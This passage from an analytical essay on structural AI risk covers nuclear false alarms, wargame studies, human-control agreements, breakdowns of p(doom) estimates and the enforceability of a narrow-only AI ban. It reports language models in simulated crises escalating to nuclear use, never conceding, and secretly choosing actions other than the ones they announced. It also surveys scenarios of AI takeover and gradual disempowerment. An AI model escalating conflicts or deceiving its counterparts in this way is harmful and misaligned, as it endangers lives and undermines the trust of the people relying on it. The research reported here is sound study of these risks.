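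Geist and Lohn suggest that AI could help make such alarms rarer, and narrow software would be enough. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and the warning system raises a false alarm once every ten years. Only about one alarm in 100 is then real. If better software reduces false alarms to one a century, about one alarm in 11 is real. The risk of a mistaken launch falls by 90 per cent if officers remain as sceptical as before, but it doesn't fall at all if they become ten times as likely to believe a false alarm. The benefit therefore depends partly on whether people keep checking a system that is almost always right.

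AI could also help states verify treaties and notice preparations for an attack. If governments were more certain of each other's intentions, they might feel safe with fewer weapons. Geist and Lohn say this would require rivals to have equally good intelligence, peaceful intentions, and justified confidence in the technology. They also expect the riskiest period to come just after a new capability appears, before anyone understands its limits.

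Software that counts launchers for a treaty also reveals where they are, which further complicates the case that it is stabilising. States could reduce this problem by sharing the images a day late, since inspectors can still count launchers in day-old images, while an attacker needs locations that are only minutes old. A regime that allowed only narrow AI would preserve both the verification benefits and the targeting dangers, because it would permit the same recognition software for both purposes.

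A recent false alarm came from a general system. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a Chinese ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst used AI again to write this up as a standard report. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, relaying a CNN investigation, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials reviewed the report and found the mistake.

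The strict version of the ban would forbid that chatbot. A narrow program might also misidentify a cargo, but it could not combine secret and public sources into a fluent report that officers took for ordinary intelligence. The loose version would allow a passive assistant with a human analyst in charge, which is roughly what the command already had.

### Wargames with language models

Researchers have also tested how general models behave when they make the decisions in a crisis. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the scenario's wording strongly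 affected the models' choices.

In the most detailed study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

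On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words without numbers to show which were more severe. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that model knew it was accidental.

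At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. The table shows how often each model went further.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for all-out war reflect one case in which Gemini chose it deliberately and two in which GPT-5.2 chose lesser nuclear options that random accidents then escalated. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

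GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. However, the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Twenty-one games are also too few to estimate the frequency of rare events. The models played only against each other, so we can't tell from the results whether people would have done better in the same games. The models were also playing to win a simulation, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

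These experiments test general models as leaders or advisers, so they do not show what narrow systems would do. A submarine tracker, for example, does not negotiate, so it cannot refuse to make a concession. Payne's results are evidence about a danger that the strict version would remove but the loose version would leave in place wherever officials consulted a passive assistant. GPT-5.2's two all-out wars began with accidents after it had already escalated a long way. That finding may apply more widely, because human leaders who brought their forces that close to nuclear war would run the same risk whatever software they used.

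A supplier might still try to sell a narrow crisis adviser, trained only on military exercises. Some participants at RAND's workshops doubted that such an adviser was possible. They thought that judging nuclear escalation takes such broad knowledge that any machine better than people at it would be better than people generally. If they are right, a ban on general AI would leave the most consequential advice to people. But Geist and Lohn thought that by 2040 a machine might play parts of a military exercise at a superhuman level, and that commanders might then trust its advice too much in a real crisis.

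### Agreements on human control

Governments have agreed more readily about the launch decision than about the systems around it. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Chernavskikh and Palayer, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly declared that they intend to keep such control. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) adds that states have not agreed on what human control means in practice. A president with six minutes to approve a software recommendation has formal control but little time to exercise judgment.

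In December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly demanded human control over entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any AI in them. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions (*General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine that voted against. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had promised to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

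After Xi met President Donald Trump in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks describes these as confidence-building measures because they include no enforcement or verification. They could still help in a flash war or a false alarm if each side believed what the other told it. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow served a similar purpose in the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973.

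New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. In November, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin declared in Shenzhen that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for it. ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* describes an agreement to announce missile tests in advance as one of the more realistic next steps. Such an agreement, which Russia already has with each of the other two countries, would make a warning system less likely to misidentify a test as an attack.

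No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the ordinary laws of war apply to them. In October 2026, 163 states supported negotiating such a treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The following month, a conference in Geneva agreed only to spend two more years developing an instrument and to leave open whether it would be binding. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

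Such a treaty would regulate weapons by what they do, so it would cover a danger that a ban on general AI misses. A narrow drone that chooses its own targets is legal under both versions of the regime, but a treaty could prohibit it. Inspectors would struggle to enforce that rule because a software update can remove the human approval step without changing how the drone looks.

Physical limits are easier to check. Some participants at RAND's workshops suggested monitoring the aircraft and other platforms that carry sensors instead of the AI. Geist and Lohn also propose verifiable agreements to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike a certain distance from mobile launchers. The extra flight time would give the launchers more time to move and leaders more time to check an alarm, however good the tracking software became.

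## How much of published AI risk estimates is structural?

None of the four mechanisms has yet caused an existential catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the probability of one from past cases. Published estimates of AI risk are personal judgements, often called "p(doom)". Growiec and Prettner quote figures from 0 per cent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) through about 50 per cent (the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligent AI would kill everyone).

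The structural share of an estimate is the part its author attributes to structural causes. We can calculate it only if the author broke the total down by cause, and very few did.

### Different questions, different answers

The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which in autumn 2023 surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard University nearly the same question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds, and let them revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave a personal estimate in an August 2025 interview with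 Rob Wiblin.

| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Almost the same | No limit | Mean 50.5% |
| Duvenaud | Destruction of almost everything he values | By 2100 | 70–80% |
| Experts on competition between AI developers | More than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm from that competition | By 2030 | Mean 16.6% |

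The first two rows differ mainly in who answered. People who attend an event on existential risk are probably more worried than most AI researchers, and they answered more than two years later, after AI had advanced considerably. The last row uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for 2030.

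Duvenaud's estimate of the probability of doom depends heavily on a value judgement. He expects competition to replace people with something more competitive, and he counts that as doom even if the successors are fairly interesting. If he thought a future of flourishing competition was good, his estimate would be only 5 to 10 per cent.

### Why few estimates are divided by cause

Subtracting one survey estimate from another might give the structural share. Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and another group for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it. The difference between the two answers should be the risk from catastrophes in which people still control their AI systems, such as wars and dictatorships.

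The mean answer was 16.2 per cent to the first question and 19.4 per cent to the second, and the medians were 5 and 10 per cent. Subtracting the second mean from the first leaves minus 3.2 per cent for all other causes. The second question covers a special case of the first, so its probability cannot be higher, and at least one group's answers must be wrong. Perhaps respondents found a named cause easier to imagine. The 2022 survey had the same problem, with means of 15.7 and 20.5 per cent.

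The wording also changed the researchers' forecasts of coverage. They gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave a date of 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so asking about jobs instead of tasks could greatly change a forecast of structural risk.

Many researchers have also focused on the possibility that AI will escape human control. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The nine statements they rated covered matters such as whether people could switch off a badly behaved AI, but none concerned competition between firms or the loss of human leverage. Someone could consistently believe that every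 AI system will remain a controllable tool and still expect gradual disempowerment. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, people most often described takeover by unaligned AI, although some emphasised instability, extreme inequality and the collapse of institutions.

Even a forecaster who takes structural risk seriously may be unable to separate it from other AI risk. When Wiblin asked Duvenaud to divide his estimate between acute and gradual disempowerment, Duvenaud gave no split. He thinks the most likely outcome is that people will go some way towards gradual disempowerment, and an alignment failure or a faster takeover will then complete it. That outcome is both gradual and acute, the kind of overlap that *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warned about.

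### A survey of AI safety researchers

Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett avoided some of these problems in a survey they ran in August 2020 and published in 2021. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five scenarios and "other".

| Scenario | Mean probability | Type of cause |
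|---|---|---|
| A single hostile superintelligent system takes over | 16% | Takeover |
| Several systems that seek influence take over | 16% | Takeover |
| AI pursues goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence | 18% | Mainly structural |
| AI helps to bring about or worsen a war between people | 15–18% | Structural or misuse |
| People misuse AI in some other way | 15–18% | Misuse |
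| Other | 25% | Unknown |

The published means add up to slightly more than 100 per cent. After rescaling to 100 per cent, war and the measurable-goals scenario together account for 31 to 33 per cent of the total. If everything under "other" were structural too, the share would rise to about 55 per cent. That is unlikely, because at least a few respondents used "other" for variations on the takeover scenarios.

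The average was a third, but respondents disagreed a great deal. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while 89 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or less to at least two scenarios. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. They answered more than two years before ChatGPT was released and more than four years before *Gradual Disempowerment* was published, so some might divide the risk differently now.

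The survey defined an AI catastrophe unusually broadly, as any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Read literally, this definition includes a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented if somebody had built it. Carlier and colleagues intended to include such cases but acknowledged that respondents may not have realised this.

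### Two personal estimates

Paul Christiano, whose scenario of measurable goals was one of the five, published his own probabilities in 2023. He gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. This total has three parts:

- 22 points for AI takeover
- 9 points for other events that kill most people, such as a more destructive war or terrorism
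- 15 points for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people "driving ourselves crazy"

If everything except takeover is structural, the structural share is (9 + 15)/46, or about 52 per cent.

Andrew Critch, who described the production web, gave a gloomier estimate in 2024, putting the chance of human extinction at about 85 per cent. He attributed 35 percentage points of this to losing control of one of the first AI systems with general intelligence, most likely before 2030, and the other 50 to a later process in which people gradually cede control and machines come to run an economy that no longer needs them. He expects this later process to happen mainly in the 2030s, with the last people dying in the 2040s. The structural share is 50/85, or about 59 per cent.

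The early risk lowers the overall probability of a gradual catastrophe, because people can gradually cede control only if they survive the first AI systems. Critch puts the chance of surviving them at 65 per cent and the overall chance of the later catastrophe at 50 per cent, so the chance of the later catastrophe if humanity survives is 50/65, or about 77 per cent. Preventing early loss of control would therefore make the gradual catastrophe more likely overall, unless the same measure also made it harder for people to cede control.

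Critch and Christiano did not label any part of their estimates "structural", so these shares depend on how we classify each item, and most of all on how we classify war. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* counts as misuse any existential catastrophe that results from human decisions rather than from autonomous AI. One of its examples is a war of extinction fought with AI that does exactly what its owners want. But a war that two governments slide into because each fears that its missiles are vulnerable is structural in the sense used here, even though people give the orders.

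| Estimate | Structural share if war is structural | Structural share if war and terrorism are misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Carlier and colleagues' survey (mean) | About a third | About 17% |
| Christiano | 52% | 33% |
| Critch | 59% | 59% (war is not a separate item) |

The first column is probably too high for Christiano, because his 9 points include terrorism, which is clearly misuse, and he does not say how many of them it accounts for. Some of the other 15 points may also be misuse, since a dictator could create a permanent dystopia on purpose. However, 7 of the 22 points for takeover are for a scenario in which the AI systems people build stay under control but then build smarter ones that do not. If competition is why nobody stops this, those 7 points are partly structural, and counting all of them would raise the share to 31/46, or about 67 per cent.

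Critch's 50 points also include some risk from deliberate choices. He expects between 1 and 10 per cent of people to accept the replacement of humanity, for reasons ranging from short-term profit to a belief that machines deserve to succeed us. AI systems might faithfully obey these people. This would count as misuse if they could replace humanity on their own, but in Critch's account they also need an economy in which competition rewards firms for doing without human workers and customers, so the process is still mainly structural.

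These percentages are rough. Christiano says his numbers have "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent another. The structural share also changes with his estimate for takeover, even if the structural risk stays the same. Raising the takeover estimate from 22 to 33 per cent would lower the structural share from 52 to 42 per cent, and reducing it to 11 per cent would raise the share to 69 per cent.

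### Newer surveys

None of the 2025 and 2026 surveys covered here gives separate probabilities for gradual and sudden loss of control. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a meeting on existential risk estimated the combined probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Their median estimate was 25 per cent and their mean was 34 per cent. One respondent put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad in itself. Another did not count disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

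Saeri and colleagues come closest to dividing risk by cause. The experts gave probabilities for catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and organisations continue their present practices, and if they also take pragmatic and cost-effective steps against AI risks. The classification in the last column below uses the definitions in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

| Risk | Present practices | Pragmatic steps | Type of cause |
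|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Misuse, misalignment or accident |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Misuse |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | Mainly structural |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | Structural pressure that leads to unsafe systems |

Adding these figures would not show what fraction of the risk is structural, because one catastrophe could count towards several rows. For example, if a company releases a model too early because a rival is about to overtake it, and a terrorist then uses the model to make a weapon, the catastrophe could count towards the rows for competition, dangerous capabilities and weapons. Eighteen of the 24 risks had a probability of at least 10 per cent, so the total would exceed 180 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one catastrophe would happen.

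Even the order of the rows is uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. They run from about 15 to 28 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 12 to 25 per cent for concentration of power. Different experts also rated different risks, because each answered only about areas they knew. People who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it.

The second column suggests some structural risks are easier to reduce than others. Experts expected pragmatic steps to more than halve the danger from competition but remove only about two-fifths of the danger from concentrated power. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits, and that technical measures can do little about this. However, each expert had to imagine the steps for themselves, and the researchers did not ask about a ban on general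 AI.

The threshold for catastrophe makes these figures a poor guide to gradual disempowerment. Losses of $100 billion are small next to the permanent loss of human influence, so a high figure might reflect harms from which people could recover. A process that takes decades may also do little measurable harm by 2030, so a low five-year figure would not be reassuring.

### Estimates that assume powerful AI already exists

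The published figures mostly apply to a future in which very powerful AI exists. Christiano's total covers the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Critch's gradual catastrophe begins after artificial general intelligence arrives.

Growiec and Prettner state this assumption most explicitly. They divide the path to extinction or permanent disempowerment into steps with four probabilities:

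p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ is the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions, and p₃ is the probability that its goals are misaligned from the start. If its goals are well aligned at first, p₄ is the probability that nobody can correct them when they later turn out to be wrong.

| Growiec and Prettner's scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Misaligned from the start | Goes wrong later | p(doom) |
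|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Radically Agnostic" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 6.3% | 19% |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9% | 10.5% | 20% |
| "Nothing Ever Changes" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.18% | 0.38% |

The first two scenarios reach almost the same total from different inputs. Growiec and Prettner's table is an illustration rather than a survey. They chose the four inputs themselves to match totals given by well-known people, and they warn readers not to attribute the inputs to those people.

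The structural part lies mostly in p₂, because Growiec and Prettner's "takeover" includes cases in which people voluntarily give up decisions to keep pace with competitors. They don't separate these cases from those in which AI seizes power, and they leave misuse and accidents out of the calculation. The "goes wrong later" column is not the structural share, even though the harm there is gradual, because it concerns AI whose goals nobody can correct.

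Growiec and Prettner assume that AI poses no existential risk unless transformative AI arrives, so if p₁ is zero, p(doom) is also zero. They define transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. A large enough collection of narrow systems could meet that definition, so a ban on general AI might not remove the whole danger. Their condition, like Christiano's condition that human labour has become obsolete, concerns how much work AI can do rather than whether a single system can do all of it. Neither condition covers the case where narrow systems take over most human work but leave some of it to people.

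We cannot recover that information from a total either. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80 per cent chance that somebody builds general AI and a 20 per cent chance of structural catastrophe overall. If x is the risk of structural catastrophe in a world with general AI, and y is the risk in a world without it, then:

0.8 × x + 0.2 × y = 20 per cent

Suppose three forecasters each put the chance of general AI at 80 per cent and the overall chance of structural catastrophe at 20 per cent. The first puts the chance of structural catastrophe at 25 per cent with general AI and zero without it, so in this forecast structural catastrophe requires general AI. The second puts it at 20 per cent either way, so general AI makes no difference. The third puts it at 10 per cent with general AI and 60 per cent without it, so the world without general AI is more dangerous. All three would publish the same total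 risk and the same structural share, but they would disagree about what a ban on general AI would do.

Asking forecasters for y directly would help, but only if they pictured a narrow-only regime. In many futures without general AI, research has stalled or a war has destroyed the chip factories, so narrow systems might not advance far either. Under a narrow-only regime, developers could keep improving narrow systems for decades, and governments would already have cooperated on a very difficult agreement. A useful survey question would have to describe both conditions. For example, it could ask people to suppose that states enforce a ban on general AI from 2030 and that narrow systems cover 90 per cent of today's work by 2060, then ask for the probability that people permanently lose their influence by 2100.

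## How much of the structural share would a narrow-only regime leave?

Without such a survey, the nearest substitute is to take a published estimate apart and judge how much of each piece would survive the ban. If s is the number of percentage points that a forecaster assigns to a structural cause, and f is the retained fraction for that cause, then:

remaining risk = (s₁ × f₁) + (s₂ × f₂) + … and so on for every structural cause

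Two parts of Christiano's estimate could be structural: 9 points for war and other events that kill most people, and 15 points for other permanent failures, such as a dystopia. The retained fractions in this table are invented, so the results illustrate the arithmetic and are not predictions.

| Retained fraction for war | Retained fraction for other failures | Points left out of 24 | Share left |
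|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 + 1.5 = 4.2 | 18% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 + 4.5 = 10.8 | 45% |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 9 + 12 = 21 | 88% |

The total depends most on the fraction for "other failures", which is unfortunately the vaguest item in Christiano's list. Raising that fraction from 0.1 to 0.8, with war held at 0.7, increases the total from 7.8 to 18.3 points. An equal rise in the fraction for war, from 0.3 to 1.0 with other failures held at 0.3, increases it only from 7.2 to 13.5.

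### A range for each mechanism

The evidence on the four mechanisms narrows these fractions a little. The ranges below are judgements, and another reader of the same evidence could reasonably move either end by 0.1 or 0.2. A value above 1 means the ban would make the danger worse.

| Mechanism | Strict version | Loose version |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive delegation | 0.3–0.7 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Loss of human leverage | 0.2–0.7 | 0.6–1.0 |
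| Correlated failure | 0.4–1.2 | 0.8–1.0 |
| Race-driven escalation | 0.6–1.1 | 0.9–1.1 |

Under the strict version, competition would still push people to delegate decisions that a narrow system can make, as the German petrol stations suggest. But a catastrophe probably requires people to give up the choice of goals and the decisions that connect one domain to another, which the strict version reserves for people. The low end of the range applies if people actually make those choices. The high end applies if regulators accept a click as human direction, or if suppliers sell a narrow product for each recurring problem. The loose version relies on human oversight, which competition weakens.

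The range for human leverage is wide because it depends heavily on how cheaply developers can build narrow systems. If these are expensive, people keep many of the less common kinds of work, and the ban also protects much of their cultural influence. Otherwise, most workers lose their bargaining power despite the ban. For political leverage, the remaining risk is probably nearer the high end of the range, since face recognition, a narrow technology, appears to weaken protest.

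For correlated failure, the strict version removes shared base models but leaves shared chips, cloud services and data. The fraction could exceed 1 if narrow systems broke down more often than the general ones they replaced.

Escalation has the highest floor because submarine trackers, missile-warning software and automated ship defences are all narrow. The fraction is below 1 because the strict version removes chatbots from military staffs and, if states obey it, ends the race to general AI. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that this race can end in only four ways: somebody stops it, one side wins and halts the rest, the racers destroy each other's ability to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. A nuclear-armed government that saw a rival about to win would have a strong motive to attack first. An effective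 ban in either version would reduce that motive, although states might then put the same engineers to work on weapons.

Christiano's items don't match the four mechanisms exactly. If we apply the escalation range to the 9 points and the leverage range to the 15, the strict version leaves between 8.4 and 20.4 points, or 35 to 85 per cent of the total. The loose version leaves between 17.1 and 24.9 points, or 71 to 104 per cent. The ends of these ranges are more plausible than they may look, because the fractions are likely to rise and fall together. For instance, cheap narrow systems would increase delegation, weaken workers and give armies better sensors, all in the same decade.

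### Corrections to the simple sum

The formula leaves out at least four factors. The table applies each separately to the middle case above, in which 10.8 of 24 points remain.

| Correction | Assumption | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 10.8 of 24 points (45%) |
| The estimate assumes powerful AI | Without a ban, the chance of general AI is 80% | 10.8 of 21.4 points (51%) |
| Competing risks | The ban removes all risk of AI takeover | 13.8 points against the original 24 (58%) |
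| Evasion | There is a 20% chance that somebody builds general AI anyway | 13.4 of 24 points (56%) |
| Rising coverage | The retained fraction for other failures grows from 0.3 to 0.7 | 16.8 of 24 points (70%) |

Christiano's 24 points apply to a world that has already built very powerful AI, which is likely but not certain without a ban. If general AI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving, and a world without it carries the same risk as a world with the ban, the baseline should be 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 10.8, or about 21.4 points, so the ban removes less risk. This correction always moves the retained fraction closer to 1, raising it if general AI is the more dangerous path and lowering it if general AI is the safer one.

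Competing risks matter because a society that escapes one catastrophe can still suffer another. Christiano puts AI takeover at 22 per cent, so the 24 structural points all fall within the other 78 per cent of futures, where the chance of structural catastrophe is 24/78, or about 31 per cent. If the ban eliminated takeover, all futures would face structural risk, and the 10.8 points would become 10.8/0.78, or 13.8. The effect is larger under Critch's estimate that only 65 per cent of futures survive the first general systems. A ban that prevented early loss of control would then reduce the overall chance of gradual catastrophe only if it pushed the retained fraction for that catastrophe below 0.65.

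A large remaining structural share is no argument against the ban, because the ban could still raise the overall chance of survival. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, start from the point that humanity has to survive every independent risk, so the overall chance of survival is the product of the separate chances. On Christiano's figures, that is 0.78 (avoiding takeover) × 0.69 (avoiding structural catastrophe), or 54 per cent. Suppose a ban raised the chance of avoiding takeover to 98 per cent and did nothing about structural risk. Overall survival would still rise to 68 per cent, although structural catastrophe would account for about 30 of the remaining 32 percentage points of risk.

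Because overall survival is the product of the chances of surviving each risk, reducing one risk makes reducing the others more valuable. Each percentage point that policy adds to the chance of surviving structural risk adds 0.78 points to overall survival today, and would add 0.98 points once takeover is nearly impossible. People tend to miss this kind of interaction. In experiments by Elga and colleagues, 2,072 participants divided an imaginary budget among three existential risks. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The survival calculation assumes that the risks are independent, but Duvenaud, for one, expects gradual disempowerment to make a takeover easier.

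Structural risk accumulates over time. Christiano counts only ten years, but a ban might last for fifty. If structural risk is 1 per cent a year with general AI, it comes to 9.6 per cent over ten years. If a ban cuts the yearly risk to 0.3 per cent but lasts fifty years, the total is 14 per cent. This comparison understates the risk from general AI, which is unlikely to stop after a decade. It also assumes that people don't learn to reduce the risk during the ban. If better institutions reduced the yearly risk by 5 per cent each year, the fifty-year total would be only about 5 per cent. Supporters of a ban count on this kind of improvement, and whether it happens may matter more than any of the retained fractions.

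Coverage, by contrast, raises the retained fraction over time. At the pace of past automation that Jones and Tonetti estimate, the share of tasks people do would fall from 19 per cent to about 13 per cent after 20 years and 8 per cent after 50. At the computer industry's faster pace, it would fall to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 2 per cent after 50. A retained fraction that is right for the regime's first decade could therefore be much too low for its fifth. This correction has the largest effect of the four in the table, and a rule that limits only the breadth of each system would not stop coverage from growing.

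### How hard would the ban be to evade?

If q is the chance that somebody builds general AI despite the ban, the overall retained fraction becomes (1 − q) × f + q × g, where g is the fraction that applies when the ban fails. The table sets g at 1, which assumes that a failed ban leaves the risk the same as if there had been no ban. Secret development by a few hostile states could easily be worse, which would put g above 1.

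The most detailed attempt to keep q small comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries without wider enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

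A cap on training compute of 10²⁴ operations starts to affect even small orchestrators. A model with eight billion parameters would reach it after training on about 21 trillion tokens, which is within the usual range for models of that size.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty, states would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored facilities. Such a cluster cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors could visit suspected sites at short notice, and the treaty would protect whistleblowers. On this view, enforcement is feasible because nearly all advanced chips depend on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them, and ASML builds the machines TSMC uses.

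Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan disagree in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They see no physical bottleneck for AI comparable to enriched uranium. The basic techniques are widely known, and models that anyone can download trail the best private ones by months, so they expect any attempt to stop AI from spreading to face "constant erosion". A single discovery that made training much cheaper could break a ban, and the damage would be greater if a society had relied on the ban and neglected its other defences.

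Each side is right about a different activity. Training a new leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors have a fair chance of finding. Running or adapting a model that is already public takes far fewer. Enforcing the loose version mainly means controlling the training of the most capable systems. The strict version also forbids weak general models, so inspectors would have to find software that many people already have.

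MIRI's proposed treaty would let people keep using existing general models, and it explicitly permits narrow work such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. It would strictly limit the training of new models but place few limits on the use of existing ones, so for most structural risks it is closer to the loose version of a narrow-only regime. The longer states wait to sign, the more capable the general models left in use would be.

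The treaty also has to deal with progress that needs no extra chips. As algorithms and data improve, new models trained with 10²⁴ operations become more capable every year. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes training much more efficient. A better method for training narrow systems would often help with general ones too, and whoever decides which research is permitted would indirectly determine how fast coverage rises.

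### What supporters expect to remain

In his chapter on tools in Keep The Future Human, Aguirre predicts that under a ban on AGI, AI agents would replace far fewer people outright, but that "huge labor displacement is still probable" over a period of years. He nevertheless expects the ban to preserve wages, and cites research by Korinek and colleagues in which wages rise with partial automation and collapse when automation goes too far. That research supports him only if the ban limits the share of tasks that are automated, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages can collapse before machines can do everything.

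He proposes several remedies for the people who would lose out, including a universal income or a universal share of assets, royalties for people whose data trained the models, and a public fund that holds stock in AI companies and pays dividends. He also wants society to value and reward work that depends on human contact. These measures could prevent poverty, but most would not restore leverage. A citizen who lives on a public dividend depends on the state without being needed by it, which is the shifted burden that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Royalties are a partial exception, because people could threaten to withhold new data as long as developers still wanted it.

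Aguirre also expects power to remain a problem even if nobody builds AGI. Companies could use AI to hold people's attention and manipulate them individually, and he admits that society's record with social media is discouraging. Releasing models openly would spread power more widely, but it would let anyone remove the safeguards. He prefers public and non-profit developers, and personal assistants with a legal duty to put their user's interests first. To be useful, such an assistant would have to be fairly general, so the strict version of a narrow-only regime would forbid one of his main defences against concentrated power, while the loose version would allow it.

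He thinks the remaining dangers are "probably manageable" as long as the permitted tools stay about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. A narrow-only regime doesn't meet that condition because it places no limit on skill, so narrow systems could become far better than people in one domain after another.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI give structural harms less weight. They list economic upheaval, incentives to strike first, and surveillance states among the dangers of AI, but write that "humanity can probably survive them". In the formula, they assign few points to structural causes, so even a high retained fraction would leave little existential risk. They add that a halt would help with mass unemployment and international instability, and that people who don't worry about misaligned AI might support it for those reasons. A halt would slow the spread of new general agents, but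 it would do less for warehouse workers or radiologists, because the treaty permits industrial and medical uses of AI.

### Would enforcement concentrate power?

Enforcing a ban could itself lead to a permanent loss of human influence, a risk that was not in the original estimate. We can add the chance of this to the formula as a term, e. If e is 2 points, the middle case rises from 10.8 points to 12.8.

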